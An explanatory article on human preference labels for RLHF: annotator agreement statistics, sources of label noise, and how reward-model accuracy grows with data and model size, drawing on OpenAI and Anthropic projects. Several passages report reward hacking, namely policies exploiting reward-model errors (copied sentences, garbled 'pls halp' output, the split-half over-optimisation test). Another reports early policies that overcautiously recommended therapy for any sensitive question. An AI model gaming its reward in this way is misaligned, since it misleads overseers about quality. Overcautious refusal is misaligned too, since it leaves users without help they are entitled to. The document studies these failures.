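# Human preference labels for RLHF: how far annotators agree, what label noise does, and how many labels are needed

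## Preference labels, agreement and noise: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict those picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. It relies on the observation that judging an answer is easier than writing one. Lambert counts this among the core intuitions for why such data works so well in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

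*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, with labels from about 40 contractors. InstructGPT's win rate against plain GPT-3, meaning the share of prompts on which a judge preferred its answer, was 85%. Even a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers have since added judgements from AI models to those from people, though the balance between the two in the latest systems is not public.

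Annotators often disagree, however. OpenAI screened and trained the InstructGPT contractors, yet pairs of them picked the same answer on only 72.6% of comparisons. On more than a quarter of comparisons, the training data therefore depended on which contractor got the task. How much harm this does depends on why they disagreed, which cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

### From a choice to a training signal

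A preference label records which of two answers an annotator preferred. An annotator is anyone who gives such judgements, whether crowdworker, contractor, expert or user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that the user should check a recent source. The annotator picks the Ramaphosa answer. A label is only a comparison, so the preferred answer may just be the less wrong of the two.

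Some projects also ask how much better the winner is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to "A" or "B" before training. Other projects collect rankings. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each one produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are strongly correlated. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to keep all the pairs from one prompt together. This matters when comparing dataset sizes, because 36 comparisons from one ranking carry much less information than 36 labels on separate prompts.

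The next step is to fit a reward model, usually a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, called the reward gap, so adding ten points to every answer's score would leave the probability unchanged. The model predicts that annotators choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 88% when it is 2. In *Lecture 2* of a course based on the same textbook, Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

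Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people made become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training makes small, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is 2.13 and the correction is larger. Now suppose many people label the same pair and 70% of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when the gap is 0.85 in A's favor, because σ(0.85) is 0.70. So disagreement can make the reward model learn a smaller gap, and the effect is the same whether the other 30% were careless or preferred B.

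In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. What it maximises is, on average over prompts x and answers y,

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

Here π is the policy's probability of writing the answer and π₀ is the starting model's. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy comes to favour answers the starting model would rarely have written, and β sets its weight. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is called the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used it because a reward model's scores are only reliable for answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy can move towards text that gets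 high scores it doesn't deserve. Another way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This avoids the computation needed to train the policy.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which two annotators choose the same answer. It is easy to understand and easy to misread, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

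κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two annotators would match if each kept their overall habits (say, choosing the left-hand answer 55% of the time) but ignored what the answers said. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose left and right equally often, which random ordering of the answers should roughly ensure, chance agreement is 50%. Raw agreement of 73% then gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46, and 63% gives 0.26, so this ten-point drop in raw agreement reduces kappa by almost half.

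The number of options matters as much when interpreting raw agreement. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, and on two of their tasks the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. Guessing among four options gives 25% agreement, so the corrected figure is (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47, which is close to the corrected figure for InstructGPT's 72.6%. The hired annotators matched the researchers on 38% of the sentiment questions and 46% of the summaries, or 0.17 and 0.28 after the same correction. A "tie" button has a similar effect. If annotators used all three options equally often, 73% raw agreement would be a kappa of 0.6.

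When one category dominates, kappa can be lower even if raw agreement is the same. Scale, a company that sells labelled data, gives an example with two reviewers judging 50 papers. Both accept 15, both reject 20, and they split on the other 15, so raw agreement is 70% and kappa is about 0.41. If ten of the joint acceptances become joint rejections, the reviewers still agree on 70% of papers, but kappa falls to about 0.22, because two people who reject most papers would often agree by chance.

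Gwet's AC, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to avoid this, keeps the same overall formula but changes the estimate of chance agreement. With two categories, this estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of one category, so it shrinks as the ratings become lopsided. On Scale's two sets of papers, Gwet's coefficient rises from about 0.41 to 0.52 while kappa falls. Real data can behave the same way. In a study of psychiatric diagnoses, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one set of ratings gave a kappa of 0.565 and a Gwet coefficient of 0.757. The choice of measure hardly matters for side-by-side comparisons in random order, because the two measures coincide when the categories are evenly balanced (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*).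 It matters a good deal for questions such as "is this answer harmful?", where nearly all the labels may be "no".

Two other measures also come up in work on preference labels. Weighted kappa is for graded answers and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so a two-step disagreement on the scale counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which suits crowdwork, where each person does a different handful of tasks.

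A kappa of 0.4 in one project and a Gwet coefficient of 0.5 in another therefore do not show which group agreed more. Geijer and colleagues also warn against comparing kappas across studies, except in broad terms. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports quadratic weighted kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, two public datasets. These values are lower than the 0.46 above, but they do not show that the annotators were worse than OpenAI's, because the three numbers measure different things. MultiPref's annotators compared two answers directly, on a scale with ties and degrees of preference, while HelpSteer2's scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference.

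### What a 73% agreement rate can mean

Even a clean figure on a known measure has more than one explanation. Assume first that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Setting this to 0.73 gives p of about 0.84. Under this model, each annotator gets about one label in six wrong, a lower rate than the 27% of pairs on which two annotators disagree.

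Now assume that no pair has a correct answer and people differ only in taste. On every pair, 84% of people prefer one answer, A, and 16% prefer the other, B. Two people picked at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², which is again 0.73, although nobody has made an error. The formula is the same, but p is now the share of people who prefer A.

| Raw agreement | Kappa (balanced choices) | p: accuracy of each annotator, or share of people on the majority side |
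|---|---|---|
| 52% | 0.04 | 0.60 |
| 63% | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| 73% | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.95 |

In the top row, 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, so two annotators agree only 52% of the time. Someone who saw only that agreement rate would probably discard the data as guesswork, even though a clear majority prefers A.

Both calculations also assume that every pair is equally hard, which is surely false. Suppose instead that everybody agrees on 46% of pairs and in effect tosses a coin on the other 54%. Agreement is again 73% (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5). The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which the model picks the same answer as the annotator. A perfect reward model would score 84% against individual annotators if all pairs were equally hard, but only 73% if they were divided into obvious pairs and coin tosses.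 Ouyang and colleagues' reward models scored 72.4% on the annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% on held-out annotators. Depending on how difficulty varies across pairs, those scores could be close to the maximum possible or more than ten points below it.

Asking the same person twice helps to separate some of these cases. An annotator who makes independent slips will contradict their own earlier choice as often as they contradict a colleague (27% of the time when p is 0.84), while one with a settled taste will repeat it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites an experiment on four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. If people were that inconsistent when comparing chatbot answers, this would be enough to explain most of the disagreement behind a 73% agreement rate, without any differences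 in values. Few projects collect the repeat labels needed to check this.

### Four sources of disagreement, and what more labels can do

Slips are the simplest case, where an annotator gets tired, skims or clicks the wrong button. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, count both slips and unclear guidelines as noise, and recommend short tasks and practice rounds. If slips occur at random, they are random flips, meaning labels reversed with a probability that does not depend on what the answers contain. More labels average them out. With annotators who are right 84% of the time, a majority of three is right 93% of the time and a majority of five 97%. Labelling additional pairs can also work, because the reward model combines what it learns across similar answers. Random flips shrink the reward gaps but still leave the better answer with the higher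 reward, and experiments that flip labels on purpose show how many flips training can tolerate.

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake, when two answers are about equally good. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that their annotators disagreed most over similar texts, which are common in RLHF because both answers often come from the same policy. The Bradley-Terry model allows for such disagreement, with a reward gap of 0.4 corresponding to a 60/40 split. It takes about a hundred labels on a single pair to tell 60/40 reliably from 50/50. Since those labels would only show which of two nearly equal answers is slightly better, the money is usually better spent on labels for other pairs.

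Then there are people who want different things, or who understood the task differently. Zhang and colleagues took pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which annotators had clearly disagreed and sorted the causes by hand. Verbosity was the most common, at 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers ran to 356 words and 53. Formatting accounted for 20% and 32%. Prompts with more than one sensible interpretation accounted for 20% and 22%, such as a request to pretend to be a database server, where one answer described the server and the other displayed its command prompt. Plain errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. (A pair could have several causes, so the figures overlap.)

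This is good evidence that much disagreement does not come from carelessness, with two reservations. The researchers had excluded pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or tied, which removed many of the close calls. Also, the three authors who sorted the disagreements by cause had a kappa of only 0.59 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, so even careful people disagree about the causes.

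More labels from the same pool of people will show how that pool divides, but not which answer is correct. Clearer instructions can remove misunderstandings, and they can also settle a conflict of values by telling annotators which value to put first. OpenAI told the InstructGPT annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so the same people presumably chose differently on some of the same kinds of prompt. A majority vote also produces a single label, but training then treats a 60/40 split the same as a unanimous verdict. Standard statistical methods for cleaning labels can make this worse. The classic one, by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates a hidden true label for each item and an error rate for each annotator. As Xu and Jurgens point out, models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators,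 never to ambiguous items. They therefore rate an annotator with unusual but consistent tastes as unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues trained some reward models on every individual label and others on majority votes. Both kinds gave disputed pairs a gap between the two responses' rewards similar to that of pairs on which people agreed. Keeping every label therefore did not help much, although it ought to, since the Bradley-Terry loss turns a split among annotators into a small gap.

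The last source is systematic error, which most annotators share. Lambert lists several examples in *Preference Data*: a liking for long answers, certain formatting, strong openings, and flattery, where an answer endorses what the user already believes. These biases produce disagreement only with the minority who resist them, and if everyone makes the same error, agreement is 100%. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that labels are good, and pursuing it for its own sake can do harm. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA research team that sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make its coders consistent. The team succeeded, but the coding put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

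When annotators share an error, collecting more labels makes the error look certain. If 60% of annotators favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident, a single annotator picks it 60% of the time, but a majority of 101 annotators picks it 98% of the time. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model has learned to score highly, including errors. Ziegler and colleagues saw something similar in their summarization work, where the policy learned to copy whole sentences from the article. Annotators preferred these copied summaries to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some annotators were using copying as a quick check for accuracy, since a sentence copied from the article cannot easily misstate it. If so, adding 600,000 labels from the same annotators to the 60,000 already collected would only have taught the policy to copy more reliably.

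## OpenAI's summarization project: closely trained contractors and 73% agreement

Poor quality control was partly to blame for the policy that copied whole sentences. Ziegler and colleagues had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, so by the time they spotted a poor annotator, they had often already trained the reward model on some of that person's labels. A year later, OpenAI tried again, collecting labels in large batches and supervising the annotators closely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes this campaign, the best documented of the early labelling campaigns. It took thousands of hours of annotators' time and produced 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which were about relationships.

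### How the team collected its labels

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few annotators and talked through disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers set no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, and told annotators they would learn this through practice and feedback.

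OpenAI recruited contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing through comparisons. Each recruit first did a paid training course on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, recruits immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

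In the main task, annotators read the summaries before seeing the post and wrote down how they interpreted them. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then read the post and marked their preference on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions were also given to others, so the team could measure agreement and show annotators the cases they had disagreed on. The project had a shared chat room, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls. They also fired the weakest performers.

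This training seems to have changed which summaries annotators preferred. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators had preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time, but the 2020 annotators rated such extracts poorly. Training may not explain the whole change, because the researchers had also removed many weak human-written summaries from the dataset.

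On news articles, however, even the closely trained annotators preferred the opening three sentences to the published summary. The researchers checked 143 of these judgements, and 20 strongly favoured the opening sentences. In 13 of those 20, the published summary left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The published summaries were website "highlights", often written for people who had already seen the headline. So some labels that had looked careless in 2019 may have reflected real flaws in the summaries.

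### The agreement figures

The often-cited agreement rate of about 73% from OpenAI's project is one of several that Stiennon and colleagues reported, each for a different set of comparisons. All the rates exclude comparisons where someone expressed no preference, and their margins of error are one standard error.

| Who agreed with whom | On which comparisons | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with each other | Training data | 72% |
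| Annotators with each other | Final evaluations | 73% ± 2 |
| Annotators with researchers | Training data, weighted by each annotator's volume | 73% ± 3 |
| Annotators with researchers | Two summaries from the same 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Two summaries from the same supervised model | 73% ± 4 |
| Researchers with each other | Hardest pairs: two summaries from one RLHF policy | about 65% |
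| Researchers with each other | Easiest pairs: a supervised model's summary against a human-written one | about 80% |
| Researchers with each other | Comparisons they had discussed | about 95% |

The contractors agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The margins of error are too wide to be sure that the first rate is higher, but training had brought the contractors about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another.

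The choice of pairs matters much more. The same researchers agreed on 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, so a project's overall rate depends heavily on how many hard pairs it contains. The rate will also tend to fall as the policy improves, because two answers from a good policy are harder to tell apart than a good answer and a bad one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a much larger labelling project, reports that even trained annotators struggled with pairs that differed subtly in tone or in how much information they gave.

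### What the 95% figure shows

Researchers disagreed on about 27% of the comparisons they hadn't discussed and still disagreed on about 5% of those they had. If the discussed comparisons were typical, discussion resolved around four-fifths of the disagreement. Most of it therefore didn't come from fixed differences in taste, at least among colleagues who had designed the task together.

It is less clear that the researchers reached the right answer through discussion. They may have agreed because one pointed out an error the other had missed, which would make the label better. They may also have agreed because they settled on a convention for weighing one quality against another, or because one of them gave way. Stiennon and colleagues don't say how many comparisons the figure is based on or how the researchers chose them.

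In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary covers the dress and the trouble with her bridal party, but wrongly says she doubts whether to try dresses on. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and causing offence, but leaves out nearly everything else. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The instructions put essence above accuracy, which favours the first summary, but didn't specify by how much. The seven could easily reach agreement through discussion, but they would be agreeing on a rule for how much a small inaccuracy should count against a summary, and a different group might have agreed on the opposite rule.

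A better test would have been to let separate groups discuss the same pairs and see whether they reached the same verdicts. This matters because the usual RLHF pipeline assumes that there is a true preference for aggregation to recover. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this holds for only some judgements, since people also give answers when they have no settled preference. In those cases, a discussion that seemed to uncover a preference would actually have created it.

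### Three labels against one

With the shared questions, the researchers could check whether annotators' errors were independent. On training comparisons with enough labels, a single annotator agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time.

Under the independence formula, an agreement rate of 72% implies that each person is right 83% of the time. A majority of three would then be right 92% of the time and would match an equally accurate researcher on about 78% of pairs. If the disagreement had come only from pairs on which everyone was guessing at random, the majority would have done no better than a single annotator, because the majority of three random guesses is still random. The five-point gain therefore suggests that people leaned towards one summary in most disputed pairs.

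A second set of figures in the same paper supports the same conclusion. On pairs from the small supervised model, single annotators matched researchers 77.7% of the time, and groups of three or more did so 84.4% of the time. If annotators and researchers were equally accurate, the formula would predict 84% for a group of three. The margins of error are two to three points, so neither check is precise. Both checks also treat the researchers' choices as the standard, and the annotators had been trained to match those choices, so neither check would reveal an error that the researchers had passed on to the annotators.

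Despite the gain from voting, the team usually bought only one label per comparison, to cover as many comparisons as possible. They did not test one label against three on the same budget, but the reward model's results give some support to their choice. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, trained mostly on single labels, matched researchers on 78.0% of the supervised-model pairs, practically the same as a single annotator. It also matched individual annotators slightly more often than they matched each other (70.8% against 68.6%), as one would expect if training had averaged out some of their mistakes.

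### Why dropping the weaker labels did not help

The researchers also tried to clean the data. For each annotator, they estimated the confidence level above which that person's labels would agree with the researchers' 80% of the time. Training only on labels above this level made the reward model less accurate, so the low-confidence labels were still useful, though they helped less than confident ones. Removing the annotators with poorer agreement rates didn't help either.

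*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) helps explain this. It rebuilt the project with open models and OpenAI's released labels, and measured the reward models' pairwise accuracy at each point of the confidence scale. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored 79.5% at point 1 and 76.5% at point 9, but only 58% to 59% at points 4 and 6, on either side of the middle. This pattern is expected, because both ends of the scale mark a confident choice. Huang and colleagues found the high score at point 1 odd because they read 1 as very low confidence.

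Annotators evidently knew when they were unsure, but their unsure labels were still somewhat predictable. A label that is right 58% of the time moves the reward model in the right direction more often than not, and discarding it also means losing a pair of summaries the model could have learned from.

These labels came from a team that had already screened out its worst members, so the result does not show that a project should keep every label from an unscreened crowd. The source of the labels may matter too. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labelled the data and a larger one learned from it. Keeping only the 30% of labels that the small model was most confident about gave a score of 71.3, compared with 63.2 for keeping them all. Filtering by confidence can therefore work, at least when machine labels are cheap enough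 to discard 70% of them.

### How accuracy grew with more labels and larger models

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to see how much the number of labels mattered. Each doubling of the data raised pairwise accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 1.8 for each doubling of model size.

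Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000 raised accuracy by a little over three points. At the same rate per doubling, another five points would take about 1.5 million comparisons. That extrapolation is rough, since the experiment covered only three doublings and the gains must shrink as the model approaches the limit set by annotator disagreement. Doubling the model's size raised accuracy more than doubling the data did, but a larger model has the same limit and needs more compute at every later step of training.

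The finding about model size has held up. Huang and colleagues trained reward models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which reached 62.8%, 66.9% and 68.9%, a gain of about two points per doubling of model size. They did not vary the amount of data, so their results do not test the 1.1-point figure.

Reward models with this modest accuracy still improved the policies a great deal. Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. They preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy about 70% of the time, or 65% after correcting for summary length.

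The reward model also favoured length more than people did. The team had people make small improvements to existing summaries, then tested whether others preferred the edited version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%. An average accuracy figure does not reveal such a bias. In a test with an earlier reward model, the researchers weakened the KL penalty. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimised policy wrote garbled complaints, many ending in "pls halp".

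### InstructGPT: the same methods on a wider range of tasks

OpenAI reused much of this procedure for InstructGPT in 2022. Annotators judged answers to almost any request, from brainstorming to fiction, instead of only summaries. Ouyang and colleagues again used a training course, detailed instructions and a chat room, and again collected only one label for most comparisons because of the cost. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, four-fifths of them from customers and the rest written by annotators. Annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, which produced somewhere between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs but far fewer independent judgements.

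The contractors' screening test measured how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a soft cutoff of 75% on both. It also measured how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. Despite this screening, their agreement rate was 72.6%, almost the same as the rate for summaries.

A second group, hired from the same companies without screening, agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%. The gap is larger than the margins of error, about 1.5 points. It may come from the comparisons each group happened to judge, or people chosen for their alertness to sensitive content may notice more to disagree about. Screening annotators for agreement with researchers did not guarantee that they would agree more with each other.

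Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the reward model had learned only the habits of particular people. They split the annotators into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% on annotators seen in training and 69.6% on new ones, and the small drop means that most of what the model had learned was common to the whole team. But the annotators had all passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so they would be expected to have much in common. The unscreened group, which provides a somewhat harder test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training annotators did. However, its members were still contractors following OpenAI's instructions, and they may differ from the people who use the model.

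### Training on disputed and undisputed pairs

If careful teams still disagree on a quarter of pairs, one could train only on the pairs that everyone agrees about. Gooding and Mansoor tried this at Google with OpenAI's summarization data in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Among the pairs with many votes, one split 11 to 11, and another went 22 to 0 against a summary that didn't mention that a married man had separated from his wife.

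They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the pairs with more than one vote: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a spread of agreement levels, and one selected at random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs. The set with a spread of agreement gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

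They then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means the same order as the experts and 0 means no relation.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
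| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor attribute the results to the difference in quality between the two summaries in a pair. When one is plainly worse, everyone agrees, but the reward model may learn only to spot obvious faults. It learns finer distinctions from closer pairs, as long as people prefer one summary often enough. This fits OpenAI's experience that it was worth keeping labels annotators were unsure about alongside those they were confident in.

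The evidence that a deliberate spread of agreement levels works better than a random selection is weaker. The random set already had a similar mix of agreement levels, and it did better on factual consistency and fluency. The highest-agreement set did best on factual consistency, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy might prefer it.

Gooding and Mansoor also trained policies on the four reward models, and the spread set again gave the best ROUGE scores. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues had found that ROUGE scores matched their annotators' preferences only about 57% of the time on output from supervised models, and about 50%, no better than chance, on output from an RLHF policy.

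## Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset: annotators' own intuitions and 63% agreement

OpenAI's researchers told their annotators what to look for and compared the annotators' labels with their own, whereas Anthropic mostly let its annotators use their own judgment. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, about topics of their own choosing. At each turn they chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one.

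For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked for advice, information or a piece of writing and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke harmful replies ("red-teaming") and picked the more harmful one. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful", but otherwise mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful.

### Screening people on their writing

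Most of the crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers looked at the 20 or so most prolific workers, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They judged workers by their conversations because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge answers well, and because a conversation is easier to spot-check than a label. They vetted a second group, hired through Upwork, in a similarly light way.

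Bai and colleagues wrote that they hoped diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller dataset with more checking. The diversity must have come largely from the conversations, since 20 people is a small group. Testing this directly would have required spending the same amount on a second, carefully checked dataset.

The data came in three parts, depending on which model wrote the replies.

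| Part | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The starting model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | Best-of-N from the same model, usually with N = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF policies, replaced roughly every week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so these 162,000 comparisons come from only about 40,000 conversations.

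Crowdworkers also marked how strongly they preferred the reply they picked. Anthropic dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference and gave the rest equal weight. OpenAI had found that its annotators' unsure labels were worth keeping, so Anthropic may have discarded some useful data.

Asking for the more harmful reply caused a larger problem. The researchers chose this wording partly because, in early trials, some people were confused by having to provoke harmful replies while picking the least harmful one. But each conversation then continued from the worse reply, so the data contained few good answers to harmful requests after the first turn. Some early policies responded to any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. Collecting more labels the same way would not have supplied the missing examples.

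### What 63% agreement meant here

The researchers labelled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. The standard error is a little under three points, so chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap from OpenAI's 73%. The dataset also excluded the comparisons that crowdworkers found closest, which should have made agreement easier.

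If researchers and crowdworkers were equally accurate, 63% agreement would mean that each was right 75% of the time. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the figure that OpenAI's agreement rate implies, only 69% of the crowdworkers' labels were correct.

That is probably too harsh. Bai and colleagues suspected that the 320 comparisons were a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set. Hard pairs lower everyone's agreement, as they had at OpenAI. The crowdworkers also had no shared definition of "helpful", so some of their disagreement must be between reasonable readings of the word.

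The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' labels. As with OpenAI's summaries, training probably averaged out some random errors in their labels.

### What the noisy labels achieved

Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For helpfulness data alone, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula, where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D the number of comparisons:

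accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

The researchers don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is 10, each doubling of the data added less than half a percentage point. If it is the natural logarithm, each doubling added about one point, close to the 1.1 points that OpenAI got from its more carefully checked labels. Doubling the model's size added half as much as doubling the data, whereas at OpenAI model size had mattered more than data. The fit was less tidy when the researchers mixed the helpfulness and red-teaming data.

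Reward models trained on the helpfulness data were also well calibrated. When the difference in reward between two replies implied that annotators would prefer one of them 73% of the time, they did so about 73% of the time.

On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model scored the intended answer higher 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% that a Google team had reported for people on the same test. The model's three most confident mistakes were all about honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a fluent answer with wrong numbers of electors far above an admission of ignorance.

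The labels may well have taught the model this. Crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often made the systematic error of preferring replies with links that didn't work.

The weekly online collection produced the clearest gain. Bai and colleagues trained one policy using about 44,000 base comparisons and another using the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 from each of the three parts, with all other settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, so the gain came from which replies people had compared rather than the number of labels. However, the crowdworkers probably got better as the project went on, so the later labels may also have been cleaner.

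Better replies were harder to compare. The final reward model's accuracy was 74% on base test pairs, 70% on rejection-sampling pairs and 67% on online pairs. The least predictable labels therefore came from data added to improve the policy, and a team that judged its data by agreement alone might have stopped collecting them.

### The split-half test

A policy trained for long enough can learn to exploit mistakes in its reward model. To see when this began, Bai and colleagues randomly split the base and rejection-sampling data into two halves of about 70,000 comparisons each and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on reward model A and used reward model B only to evaluate it.

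One can think of each model's score for an answer y as a sum of three parts:

score_A(y) = quality(y) + shared error(y) + error_A(y)

score_B(y) = quality(y) + shared error(y) + error_B(y)

Suppose several mislabelled pairs in the first half happen to favour replies that open with a joke. Reward model A learns to score jokes slightly higher, and the policy learns to tell them. A's score goes up, but B's does not, because B was not trained on those pairs. If the policy had become more helpful, both scores would have risen. A widening gap between the scores therefore shows that the policy is exploiting something peculiar to the first half.

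The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which A's score rose above the other. These samples are answers the policy generated during reinforcement learning, so the figure measures how long one could safely train on these reward models, not how many labels to buy. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

Label noise is only one possible cause of the gap. The two halves contained different conversations, so each reward model would have had its own errors even with perfect labels. The test also can't detect errors the two models share, because these cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If crowdworkers in both halves liked replies with broken links, both scores would rise as the policy invented more links. Bai and colleagues also warn that the two models' failures may be correlated.

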